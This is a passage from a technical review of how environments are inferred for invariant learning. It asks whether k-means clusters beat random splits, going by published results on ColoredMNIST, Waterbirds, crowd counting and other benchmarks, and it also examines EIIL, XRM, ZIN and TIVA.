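Clusters can still usefully identify the colour of each digit, but we need the label to turn them into environments. One way is to weight the examples within each colour cluster, as in SCILL's second step. A digit whose colour matches its label gets a weight of 0.5/0.85 ≈ 0.59, and a conflicting one gets 0.5/0.15 ≈ 3.33. Within each cluster, both labels then have equal weight, shape matches the label for 75% of the total weight, and colour no longer predicts the label. ERM on the weighted data would also prefer shape, so most of the benefit comes from the weights. Le and colleagues achieved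 a similar effect by using the less common class in each cluster.

Another way is to cluster each class separately and then combine clusters from different classes. In ColoredMNIST, this would ideally give a red and a green cluster for each label. Joining clusters of the same colour gives the colour split again, which fails. The split that works joins the red digits with label 1 to the green digits with label 0, and pairs the remaining two clusters. K-means does not determine which pairing is right. Joining the largest cluster of each class would be correct here, but only because most examples in both classes have a colour that matches their label.

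A split can use the label without breaking invariance. The split by whether colour matches the label uses both input and label, and leaves the relation between shape and label at exactly 75%. A corollary in Lin and colleagues' paper appears to rule out any use of the label, since its list of cases that violate the requirement of a stable relation for invariant features includes splits based on the label and splits based on both the input and the label. But the corollary concerns what a method could choose. A method that can compute any function of the label can put all examples with label 1 in one part and all those with label 0 in the other. The part then determines the label, so $H(Y \mid X_v, E) = 0$ and every imperfect invariant feature looks unstable. This proves only that some splits using the label break invariance.

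A method that searches freely for a split can end up with a useless one that separates examples by label. EIIL looks for the split that most violates invariance for a reference model. Creager and colleagues show that, in a simplified version that sorts examples into bins by the model's output, separating the two labels is one of several best solutions. If the reference model classifies by colour, there are two bins, red and green, and the violation is largest when the two labels in each bin are in different environments. Putting label 1 from both bins in the same environment gives the useless split by label, while putting it in opposite environments gives the useful split by whether colour matches the label. The simplified objective has the same value for both splits.

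IRMv1's single-number penalty does differ between the two splits. On the colour classifier, it is 2.24 for the useful split. It is zero for the split by label, because the classifier is right for 85% of the digits with each label. This difference may help explain why EIIL did well on ColoredMNIST, where it used this penalty.

### Models that cannot represent the best predictor

The argument against clusters of inputs assumes that the model can represent $P(Y \mid X)$. A restricted model may have different best-fitting parameters in different clusters even though the true relation is the same everywhere. For example, let $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and fit a straight line. K-means with K = 2 splits the data at zero, and the best line has a slope of −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The penalty would treat $x$ as unstable, although $x$ determines $y$ completely.

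Such differences can also help. Liao and colleagues fitted linear regressions to simulated data with five features that determine the outcome and five that do not. They selected samples so that one irrelevant feature correlated with the outcome, and included a product of three relevant features, which a linear model cannot represent. The average size of the weights on the irrelevant features was 0.68 for ERM, 0.52 for IRM with k-means clusters, and 0.30 for IRM with Decorr. Like k-means, Decorr ignores the outcome, but it looks for subsets where the features are nearly uncorrelated.

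With k-means, the smaller weights did not consistently improve predictions. The test error was 2.34, compared with 2.24 for ERM and 1.85 for Decorr. When Liao and colleagues replaced the product with its exponential, k-means lowered the error from 2.64 to 2.00. They suspect that k-means is often a poor choice for IRM because its clusters tend to differ in the features' average values but not much in how the features relate to each other.

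Restricted models may also explain why Teney and colleagues gained from clusters of question words, which depend only on the input. Their classifiers are linear, so the best settings can differ between clusters. Chen and colleagues note that such clusters need not meet either of their criteria. But the criteria are for completely eliminating a model's reliance on spurious features, so a split that violates them can still reduce that reliance.

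### When noise in the label becomes an environment

Liao and colleagues objected to using the label because two examples with identical features can end up in different environments by chance. Splitting ColoredMNIST by whether colour matches the label leaves shape equally reliable in both parts, even though a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, which seems likely to cause such chance separations. Shape stays equally reliable because Arjovsky and colleagues chose each digit's colour after flipping the labels, so whether the colour matches is unrelated to whether the label was flipped.

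The objection would be valid if the dataset were changed slightly so that colour followed the digit's shape in 90% of cases, regardless of the final label. Colour and label would then agree when both match the shape (0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675) or when neither does (0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025). Shape would match the label in 0.675/0.70 = 96% of these digits, but in only 0.075/0.30 = 25% of the rest. The split would mostly separate correct labels from flipped ones, and an invariance penalty would discourage the model from using shape.

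In this version of the dataset, shape and colour are no longer independent given the label, so Chen and colleagues' assumption fails. Colour also adds nothing to a prediction that already uses shape. A flexible model trained by ERM on enough data would therefore ignore colour even without environments.

Liao and colleagues assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in training and test data, so environments should not depend on the label once the input is known. The original ColoredMNIST violates this assumption because the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. Splits by input are safe under the assumption, but they can improve on ERM only if the model is restricted or the data are limited. If the assumption fails, the split has to use the label, and whether that is safe depends on how the spurious feature arises. A background that someone chose to match the recorded label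 behaves like the colour in the original ColoredMNIST. In income records, a spurious feature may instead depend on a person's other characteristics. Splitting by whether the feature matches the label could then mostly separate out people whose income is unusually high or low for their characteristics.

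## Do k-means environments beat a random split?

If clusters computed from the input cannot expose a spurious feature to a flexible model, invariant learning should do no better with k-means clusters than with random groups. Random groups differ only by chance, so in theory IRM finds the same solution on them as ERM. In practice, the penalty also changes how a network trains. A network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores, so the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is not zero. The penalty therefore discourages memorisation however the data are split. An experiment that compares clusters only with ERM cannot separate the effect of the clusters from that of the penalty.

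Liao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, training IRM on k-means clusters, random splits, the environments that came with the data, and the output of their own method, Decorr.

### How Decorr splits the data

Decorr looks for a subset of examples in which the features are nearly uncorrelated. The idea comes from the observation that models trained on uncorrelated features usually cope well when correlations change. To form the first of K environments, Decorr gives each example $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0.1 and 1 and minimises

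$$\sum_{j,\,k} \left(r^w_{jk} - \delta_{jk}\right)^2 + \lambda \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

Here $r^w_{jk}$ is the weighted correlation between features $j$ and $k$, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero when no two features are correlated. The second keeps the average weight near $1/K$, so the environment does not become too small. Each example then joins the environment with probability $w_i$. Decorr repeats this on the remaining examples until it has K − 1 environments, and the leftover examples form the last one.

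Liao and colleagues illustrate the difference between Decorr and k-means with two positively correlated features. Decorr splits the data into one environment where the features are almost uncorrelated and another where they are positively correlated. The two k-means clusters differ only in their means.

To see why, suppose two features are Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The variance is then 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. K-means with K = 2 splits the data at the midpoint of the diagonal, which removes about 64% of the variance in that direction and leaves 0.65 in each half. The correlation falls to (0.65 − 0.2)/(0.65 + 0.2) = 0.53 in both clusters, so comparing the clusters reveals no change in the correlation.

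### Test errors

The table gives test errors from Liao and colleagues, with standard deviations in brackets. Errors are mean squared error for room occupancy and the simulations, and the percentage of wrong predictions for the other rows.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM, random split | IRM, k-means | IRM, Decorr | IRM, given environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 43.33 (0.14) | 40.16 (0.16) | 41.93 (0.52) | 34.89 (6.24) | 30.18 (0.94) |
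| Waterbirds | 25.76 (0.23) | 22.96 (0.43) | 24.32 (0.65) | 22.70 (0.44) | 22.36 (0.08) |
| Room occupancy | 0.773 (0.000) | 0.824 (0.093) | 0.352 (0.009) | 0.268 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.021) |
| Financial indicators, three training years | 45.02 (0.00) | 45.95 (0.28) | 45.20 (0.34) | 43.99 (0.10) | 45.86 (0.14) |
| Financial indicators, one training year | 46.79 (0.01) | 46.57 (0.26) | 46.79 (0.28) | 43.96 (0.25) | – |
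| Daily stock prices | 50.33 (0.10) | 50.11 (0.35) | 50.02 (0.30) | 49.13 (0.34) | – |
| Simulation, product term | 2.24 (0.17) | 2.36 (0.24) | 2.34 (0.18) | 1.85 (0.35) | – |
| Simulation, exponential term | 2.64 (0.16) | 2.12 (0.50) | 2.00 (0.15) | 2.12 (0.36) | – |

K-means clearly beat both a random split and ERM only on room occupancy. On the two image datasets, it did worse than a random split.

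The room occupancy task is to estimate how many people are in a room from sensors for temperature, light, sound and carbon dioxide. K-means cut ERM's error by more than half, while environments based on the time of collection did slightly worse than ERM. The random split is a weak control here because its training error was 0.587, compared with 0.026 for ERM and 0.044 for k-means. With random groups, the penalty apparently kept the network from fitting the data at all. But k-means also beat ERM, which has no penalty, so its advantage does not depend on this control.

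On Waterbirds, the "given" environments are the ideal split, by whether the background matches the bird. This split lowered the error by only 3.4 points, and a random split lowered it by 2.8, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from training with the penalty rather than from the choice of split. These are average errors, and Liao and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, which might have separated the methods more clearly. V-REx on the ideal split had an error of 33.5%, much worse than ERM, so a good split does not guarantee a good result.

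The financial data contain indicators for US companies from 2014 to 2018, and the task is to predict whether a company's stock will rise over the following year. Each year is a recorded environment. With three training years, k-means beat the random split by 0.75 points but did not beat ERM. Inferred environments are most needed with one training year, because there are no recorded environments to compare. In that setting, k-means had the same average error as ERM, but its error on the worst task was 54.7%, compared with 52.0% for the random split and 51.1% for ERM. The daily stock data provide little evidence about any method, since every error is close to that of a coin toss.

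The two simulations are the linear regressions with five irrelevant features from the previous section. With the exponential term, k-means lowered ERM's error by 0.64 and random splits lowered it by 0.52, so most of the improvement did not require clusters. Reducing the weights on the irrelevant features depended more on the clusters. With the product term, random splits left an average weight of 0.73, slightly more than ERM. With the exponential term, the average weight was 0.77 for ERM, 0.70 for random splits and 0.58 for k-means.

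In another simulation, the environments differed in how noisy the data were. One set of features determined the outcome and another set was an effect of it. Liao and colleagues measured how far the learned coefficients were from the true ones, using four different numbers of features:

| Number of environments | ERM | Random split | K-means | Decorr | True environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
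| 2 | 0.28–0.29 | 0.27–0.29 | 0.21–0.28 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.02–0.07 |

K-means beat a random split every time with three environments, but with two it did so only when there were very few features. The difference may come from a symmetry that three clusters do not have. All the environments are centred on zero, so k-means with K = 2 should cut the data into two mirror-image halves. A linear regression through the origin has the same best coefficients in both halves, which leaves no difference for IRM to use.

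### What was in the ColoredMNIST clusters?

Liao and colleagues flipped only 10% of the labels in their ColoredMNIST, compared with 25% in the original. Shape therefore matches the label in 90% of the training digits, and colour in 85%. Shape and colour disagree on 22% of the digits, and shape matches the label in 61% of those. Following shape is now the most accurate rule for the pooled data, and it would give a test error of about 10%.

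ERM's error was 43%, and even IRM with the true environments still had an error of 30%. The networks were therefore far from the best rule for their own training data. A penalty that only limits memorisation could help here, which may be why the random split beat ERM by three points. The change in label noise also affects EIIL, which matched the recorded environments on the original dataset but had an error of 77% here, probably because its reference model relied more on shape, so its split made shape look unstable.

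To see how the environments differed, Liao and colleagues counted the conflicting digits in each one:

| Split | Conflicting digits in environment 1 | Conflicting digits in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.15% | 14.83% |
| K-means | 15.32% | 14.68% |
| True environments | 19.89% | 10.09% |
| Decorr | 40.24% | 4.72% |

On this measure, the k-means clusters look like a random split, but so would a perfect split by colour, because colour fails to match the label for 15% of the red digits and 15% of the green ones. A split by shape would also give 15% in each part. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether k-means found the colour, the shape, or something unrelated to both, such as the thickness of the pen stroke.

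Le and colleagues found nearly pure colour clusters in the original ColoredMNIST, but in their data colour predicted the label better than shape did. Here shape is the better predictor, so the network may have learned different features. Measuring cluster purity for colour and for digit would have shown whether the clusters followed either one. Even pure colour clusters would not have helped IRM, because colour does not vary within them.

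Decorr's environments differ much more because shape and colour are correlated in the training data. A subset without this correlation must contain unusually many digits whose shape and colour indicate different labels. Such digits make up about 61% of that subset in Decorr's split, compared with 2% of the rest of the data.

IRM gives both environments equal weight, which may be a second reason for Decorr's lower error. Based on the shares in the table, environment 1 contains about 29% of the digits, so equal weighting raises the share of conflicting digits in the weighted data from 15% to 22.5%. This makes colour less useful even without a penalty. The benefit was also unreliable, since the standard deviation of Decorr's error was 6.24 points, nearly as large as its 7-point lead over k-means.

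### Bird species and the number of clusters

Ye and colleagues compared soft k-means, Decorr and random splits on photographs of 200 bird species. They clustered features from the last layer of a ResNet-50 and trained with an IRM penalty and a second penalty that compresses the features. The table gives test accuracy in percent for different values of K. ERM reached 90.41%.

| Split | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 |
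|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft k-means | 90.89 | 90.73 | 90.84 | 91.13 | 90.89 |
| Random | 90.57 | 90.50 | 90.73 | 90.88 | 90.80 |
| Decorr | 90.84 | 90.62 | 90.54 | 90.41 | 90.20 |

K-means had the highest accuracy for every K, but its average lead over random splits was only 0.2 points, or about 12 of the 5,794 test images. Random splits achieved about 60% of k-means' improvement over ERM. The paper gives no standard deviations. Batch size had a larger effect than the choice between k-means and random groups. With K = 5, k-means accuracy rose from 90.59% to 91.34% as the batch size rose from 8 to 40. The k-means and Decorr results above use a batch size of 24, but the paper doesn't give the batch size for the random splits.

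Decorr's accuracy fell steadily as K increased. Ye and colleagues suggest that its environments became too small for IRM to learn from. K-means and random splits both did best at K = 5, so the peak in k-means accuracy there is not evidence that the data contain five natural environments.

They also checked that the k-means clusters had different feature distributions, and took this as a sign that the split was effective. But k-means groups examples by their features, so the distributions would differ whether or not any feature's relation to the label changed between clusters.

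The bird photographs are an imperfect test of invariant learning because nobody built a shift into them. Ye and colleagues built one into a plant dataset by drawing 75% of each class's training images from winter and spring. On that dataset, IRM with five k-means clusters reached 69.33%, compared with 68.47% for ERM, but Ye and colleagues did not report a result for a random split.

### Crowd counting

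Chen, Xia and Wang (2026) made a newer comparison in *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting*, training networks to count people in one collection of photographs and testing them on another. They described each image by the means and standard deviations of its network channels, much as Matsuura and Harada had done. Their own method forms many small groups of similar images, then runs k-means on the centres of those groups. Training brings the clusters' average content features closer together and makes style features more similar within each cluster.

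The next table gives the average counting error, in people, for two of their tests. ShanghaiTech A contains denser crowds than ShanghaiTech B, and UCF-QNRF is a larger and more varied collection. The model in the first row uses neither the clusters nor the training terms that go with them.

| Split | Train on ShanghaiTech A, test on B | Train on ShanghaiTech B, test on UCF-QNRF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 171.4 |
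| Random | 12.8 | 169.2 |
| K-means | 12.9 | 166.1 |
| Their method | 11.1 | 160.3 |

K-means and random groups were nearly tied in the first test, and k-means was about 2% better in the second. K-means did separate sparse crowds from dense ones, which is a relevant difference, but this hardly made the counts more accurate. On ShanghaiTech A, the median number of people per image varied by 271 between k-means clusters, compared with 91 between random groups. On ShanghaiTech B, the figures were 93 and 21.

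The number of clusters mattered at least as much as how Chen and colleagues formed them. In the first test, their method's error was 12.8 with three clusters, 11.1 with four and 12.6 with five. With three clusters, it did no better than random groups with four. When they trained on ShanghaiTech B and tested on A, going from three clusters to four raised the error from 97.5 to 119.3. They compared the three kinds of split at the number of clusters that gave their own method its lowest test errors, which may have favoured it.

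### Recovering known environments

Simulated data can show whether k-means environments work as well as the true ones. In *Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability*, Ge, Arık and colleagues (2022) generated tables of variables with known causes and effects. The data came from two to five environments, and the correlation between the spurious variables and the outcome differed between environments.

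Their method learns a causal graph in each environment, while a shared network layer keeps the variables that predict the outcome the same across environments. The final graph contains only the edges found in every environment. When the environments are unknown, the method creates them with k-means, choosing K by the elbow method and silhouette score. It then repeats examples from small clusters until all clusters are the same size.

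With 3, 4, 5 or 9 variables, k-means and the true environments gave the same error on shifted test data. With 20 variables, the error was 0.061 for k-means and 0.007 for the true environments. The number of wrong edges in the graph rose only from one to two, so a small mistake in the graph can accompany a large loss of accuracy. Ge and colleagues describe the difference as very small, which is true only for the smaller graphs.

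The paper leaves unclear whether k-means beat ordinary training on the largest graphs, because it reports two different errors for a plain network. The error is 0.018 in the main results, which is better than k-means, and 0.094 in the appendix, which is worse. The main results also list an error of 0.007 for the new method, which is the figure for known environments.

Ge and colleagues did not compare k-means environments with a random split. On simulated data, the error fell from 0.110 with one environment to 0.022 with two and 0.020 with seven. But requiring an edge to appear in two separate graphs can remove accidental edges even if the data are split at random, so without that comparison we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the clusters.

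### Where k-means helped

K-means did best when the data it clustered showed a change in conditions. In the simulation with different noise levels, an example far from the centre probably came from a noisy environment. Ge and colleagues generated the variables in each environment with a different random seed and different noise, so the inputs could reveal the environment. The same may be true of room sensor data, since an empty room at night and a full one during the day give very different readings, but Liao and colleagues did not examine what their clusters contained.

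In ColoredMNIST, the images from the two environments differ systematically only in how often shape and colour point to the same label. With 10% label noise, they do so in 82% of the digits from one environment and 74% from the other. Even the best possible classifier would identify the environment from the images alone only 54% of the time, so no clustering of the images could recover it.

The crowd-counting results show that visible differences alone are not enough to beat a random split. A restricted model may also help. The regressions above are linear, and Teney and colleagues also used linear classifiers when their clusters of question words clearly beat a random split.

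### Tuning and missing controls

The method that a paper proposes usually wins that paper's comparisons. Decorr beat k-means in nearly all of the experiments by Liao and colleagues, while soft k-means beat Decorr in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, who had adopted soft k-means as their own method. Small experimental choices can favour one method. For the image datasets, Liao and colleagues removed the term that controls the size of Decorr's environments, but they describe no similar adjustment for k-means. On room occupancy, they used three environments because all the partition methods had high training errors with two. This choice applied to every method, but it is unclear whether k-means would still have beaten ERM with two environments.

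Many other studies have no random split. Matsuura and Harada did not try random groups, which would have directly tested their view that the clusters helped by capturing image style. Thomas and colleagues note that they partitioned the data only by clustering, and suggest faster alternatives such as random projection hashing, which groups examples by a few random directions in feature space.

*Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* compares its inferred environments with random groups, but only on how much the environments differ from one another. On a set of molecules, the inferred environments had significantly more distinct distributions. With thousands of molecules, though, even a small difference can be highly significant, and environments can have distinct distributions without any change in how a spurious feature relates to the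 label.

Recent work still doesn't compare k-means environments with a random split. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) lists ten comparison methods for its original benchmarks, including EIIL and ZIN, but neither k-means nor a random split. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also test neither in *ProME*, where they split the data in half by how strongly a model's features support each example's label.

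Their results do show another way to misjudge a split, which is to compare accuracy only after retraining with group labels. They tested four versions of their training on Waterbirds, varying the split and the invariance penalty, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 68.95% to 81.15%. After they retrained the last layer on validation images with group labels, the range shrank to 90.34% to 91.59%. Removing the penalty had lowered accuracy by 5.9 points before retraining, but made almost no difference afterwards. If k-means and random splits gave similar results after this kind of retraining, the group labels might have hidden a difference between them.

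## Do splits based on errors or extra information avoid these failures?

K-means ignores the labels, so one alternative is to build environments from something that depends on them, such as a trained model's errors. Another is to use information beyond the inputs and labels, such as when or where each example was collected. Only this outside information can overcome a basic limit on what can be learned from pooled data.

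### Two explanations for the same data

The pooled ColoredMNIST frequencies do not show which feature is invariant. Lin and colleagues describe two ways to produce them:

- Shape is invariant and matches the label in 75% of examples in both environments. Colour matches it in 80% of one environment and 90% of the other.
- Colour is invariant and matches the label in 85% of examples in both environments. Shape matches it in 80% of one environment and 70% of the other.

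In both cases, pooling two equal environments gives data in which shape matches the label 75% of the time, colour 85%, and both 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75%. The other entries in the table are also the same, so a method that uses only inputs and labels learns the same model in both cases, and that model must be wrong in at least one.

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any pooled distribution of inputs and labels, some other process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. The theorem applies to k-means clusters, with or without the label, and to splits by a model's errors.

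To test the two cases, they built a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is invariant and shape matches the label in only 10% of test examples. The table gives test accuracy in percent. LfF ("learning from failure") trains a model with extra weight on examples another model gets wrong.

| Method | ColoredMNIST (shape invariant) | MCOLOR (colour invariant) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
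| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

We can check that the methods without environments learned the same model on both datasets. Suppose a model follows shape for a share $a$ of the digits whose shape and colour disagree, and follows colour for the rest. Its expected test accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65a$ on ColoredMNIST and $0.85 - 0.75a$ on MCOLOR. EIIL's 67.2% on ColoredMNIST corresponds to $a = 0.88$, which predicts 19% on MCOLOR, close to the actual 17.8%. The same calculation predicts 80% for ERM and 72% for LfF, also close to the results. It predicts 20% for IRM, but IRM reached 84.7% because it uses the recorded environments, which differ between the two datasets.

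Recorded environments do not guarantee the right answer either. Lopez-Paz notes that IRM is still underspecified when the environments are known, because the training data cover only some of the possible environments and contain finitely many examples from each.

### EIIL and its reference model

In EIIL, Creager and colleagues look for the two environments in which a reference model most violates invariance. They give each training example a probability of belonging to each environment, then adjust these probabilities to maximise the IRMv1 penalty while keeping the reference model fixed. Finally, they train a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

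For a classifier with two labels, $y_i = 1$ or $-1$, and a score $s_i$ in favour of label 1, example $i$ contributes the following to the gradient in the penalty:

$$g_i = -\frac{y_i s_i}{1 + e^{\,y_i s_i}}$$

Each example's contribution is negative if the reference model classifies the example correctly and positive if it does not. Contributions with opposite signs cancel when they are in the same environment. EIIL divides both environments' losses by the size of the whole dataset, so in this setting its best split, the one with the largest penalty, puts all the correctly classified examples in one environment and all the errors in the other.

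On Waterbirds, group DRO with EIIL's environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while using the true groups gave 84.6%. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, EIIL's environments raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, while the true groups gave 69.8%.

These gains require a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. If it relies on the invariant feature instead, EIIL separates the examples by whether the invariant feature matches the label, and the new model learns to avoid that feature. Lin and colleagues show this reversal in simulated data where the invariant feature matches the label at a constant rate, while the spurious feature matches it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and less often in the second. The table shows the percentage of pooled examples in which each feature matches the label, then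 the percentage accuracy in the worst of four test environments. ZIN splits the data by time in this experiment.

| Invariant match | Spurious match | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| 90 | 95 | 23.4 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| 80 | 85 | 25.8 | 49.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| 80 | 90 | 15.1 | 56.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
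| 80 | 95 | 7.6 | 59.4 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

EIIL did worse than ERM only in the first row, where the invariant feature is stronger. In the other rows, it did better than ERM but worse than IRM with the true environments.

Creager and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the label noise in ColoredMNIST. EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the recorded environments when they flipped more than 20% of the labels. It failed when they flipped less than 10%, where shape predicts the label better than colour does. When they replaced the ERM reference model with a rule based only on colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

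One way to get a more biased reference model is to stop training early, which Creager and colleagues found helpful on Waterbirds. Another is to repeat the inference. *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022) trains a new reference model on the larger inferred environment, where the spurious feature is usually more reliable, and uses it to split the data again. Mishra and Liu tested this on digits placed over photographs, with one photograph for each digit class. When only 1% of the digits in one recorded environment and 2% in the other had a different background from the rest of their class, repeating the inference clearly beat EIIL. When these shares were 10% and 20%, both methods did worse than IRM with the recorded environments, and ERM did best. Repetition therefore strengthens an existing bias towards the background but does not create one.

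### XRM and errors on held-out examples

Methods like EIIL often depend on stopping before the network has memorised its training data. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by judging each example with a network that did not train on it. XRM, short for cross-risk minimisation, has three steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train a network on each.
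2. During training, let each network also predict the labels of the other half. If it predicts a different label with confidence $p$, replace the current label with the prediction with probability $\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
3. After training, put every example whose original label at least one network gets wrong into one environment, and all other examples into the other.

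With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label with probability 0.8, and one made with 50% confidence never replaces it. If one network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the other may then train on that image with the label "landbird". Both networks therefore come to rely more on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end of training, a choice that requires no group labels.

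They then split each environment by class and trained with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with the recorded groups. Averaged over four datasets, it was 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with the recorded groups. The results also depend on the training method used after the split. When examples were discarded to make the groups equal in size, XRM's groups gave only 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% for the recorded groups.

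On benchmarks with recorded domains, the gains were smaller. Pezeshki and colleagues used CORAL, which makes feature correlations similar across environments. On PACS, CORAL reached 83.8% with XRM's environments and 85.0% with the recorded domains, compared with 83.4% for ERM.

XRM assumes that networks learn the spurious feature before the invariant one, even if the spurious feature is the weaker predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four versions of ColoredMNIST. Accuracy is in percent, and the figures for XRM are from group DRO trained on the environments XRM found.

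| Invariant feature | Shape match | Colour match | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 85 | 37 | 71 |
| Shape | 85 | 75 | 67 | 82 |
| Colour | 75 | 85 | 85 | 57 |
| Colour | 85 | 75 | 75 | 40 |

XRM helped whenever shape was invariant, even when shape was the stronger feature, which is a difficult case for EIIL. It did harm whenever colour was invariant. The size of the harm is uncertain, because by the earlier calculation a model that scores 71% in the first row should score about 15% in the third, not 57%. Something other than the pooled data, perhaps the training settings, must have differed between the two experiments.

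Wrong labels are also a problem, as they are for other methods that look for conflicting examples. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, which uses the same kind of confident held-out error to find wrong labels.

### Splitting by time, place or other side information

ZIN avoids relying on a reference model's errors by using side information $Z$ about each example. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns the example to K environments, with probabilities that add up to 1. Lin and colleagues train this function together with the model:

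$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( R_k(w \circ \Phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \right)$$

$R$ is the loss on all the data, and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. The classifier $w$ is shared by all environments, while $w_k$ is fitted to environment $k$ alone. The difference in brackets is how much a separate classifier would reduce the loss in environment $k$. Training chooses $\rho$ to make these differences large and the features $\Phi$ to make them small.

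The impossibility theorem does not apply, because the side information is not part of the inputs or labels. If the input does not reveal the side information, the split also avoids the problem with clusters computed from the input. In every row of the simulation results above, ZIN came within 0.7 percentage points of IRM with the true environments.

ZIN needs side information that meets the two requirements for a split given earlier, so Lin and colleagues rule out any variable that is a direct cause or effect of the label. Checking this requires knowing how the data arose.

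### Looking for side information in the input

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method intended to work without such knowledge. TIVA looks for attributes of the input that are independent of the label and uses them in place of ZIN's side information. One version selects input columns, and another learns new features.

The justification comes from causal graphs, which show which variables directly affect which others. Tan and colleagues assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only if the graph implies it. Under this assumption, an attribute that is independent of the label cannot be an effect of it. Once the label's direct causes are known, a variable that is not an effect of the label does not help predict the label. In their setting these causes are the invariant features, so splitting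 by the attribute leaves them stable.

ColoredMNIST has an attribute that is a counterexample to this argument, namely whether shape and colour point to the same label. They agree in 67.5% of the digits with either label, so agreement is independent of the label and passes TIVA's test. Yet a high digit has label 1 with probability 0.944 when they agree and 0.346 when they disagree, so a split by agreement makes shape look unstable. Faithfulness fails because agreement depends on colour, which is an effect of the label, but the symmetry of the dataset makes agreement statistically independent of the label.

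TIVA's split is also a function of the input, so a flexible predictor that uses the whole input satisfies IRM's constraint. TIVA can remove a spurious feature only if the predictor cannot fully use the attributes that define the split. In the time simulation, the version that selects columns scored 79.6% in the first row of the table but only 34.8% in the last, where ZIN scored 64.7%.

### Faces, houses and land cover

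Lin et al. and Tan et al. used the same three real datasets. In their version of CelebA, the task is to recognise smiling faces, and gender is the spurious feature. The house-price models train on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and predict prices for houses built from 1951 to 2000. The land-cover models train on satellite measurements from outside Africa and classify measurements from Africa.

| Method | CelebA, worst accuracy (%) | House prices, worst squared error | Land cover, accuracy in Africa (%) |
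|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6 | 0.670 | 58.3 |
| EIIL | 50.5 | 1.391 | 64.8 |
| ZIN | 67.3 | 0.482 | 66.1 |
| TIVA, selected columns | 45.7 | 0.429 | 68.3 |
| TIVA, learned features | 60.3 | 0.427 | 68.3 |
| IRM, environments chosen by people | 75.0 | 0.682 | – |

On CelebA, ZIN's side information consisted of up to seven annotated attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". With one attribute it did no better than ERM, with four it reached 63.5%, and with all seven it reached 67.3%. One of the seven, "high cheekbones", is a questionable choice because smiling raises the cheeks, so the attribute may be partly an effect of the label.

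For house prices, ZIN used the year of construction. When Lin and colleagues gave IRM five ten-year periods as environments, it did no better than ERM, so success depended on how they divided the years as well as on knowing them.

In land cover prediction, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as side information but only 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate's direct connection with land cover, the label being predicted. EIIL came close to ZIN without any side information. All of these methods were less accurate than ERM in familiar regions, where ERM reached 75.9%, ZIN 72.2% and TIVA about 68%.

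### Assigning examples by prediction loss

A split can also group examples that follow the same rule. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* does this for trajectories, which record how a system changes over time. Each environment $e$ has a model $h$ with shared parameters $\theta$ and its own parameters $\phi_e$. Trajectory $i$ goes to the environment whose model best predicts its rate of change:

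$$e_i = \arg\min_e \int \left\lVert \frac{dx^i_t}{dt} - h(x^i_t;\, \theta,\, \phi_e) \right\rVert^2 dt$$

Here $x^i_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$. The prediction loss replaces the squared distance in k-means. The table gives mean squared test errors, in thousandths, for one of the three base models in the paper.

| Assignment | Predators and prey | Chemical reaction | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
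| One environment for all | 74.1 | 9.60 | 67.1 |
| Random | 73.8 | 9.36 | 65.8 |
| One environment per trajectory | 0.49 | 1.65 | 41.1 |
| Prediction loss | 0.08 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| True environments | 0.07 | 0.13 | 6.6 |

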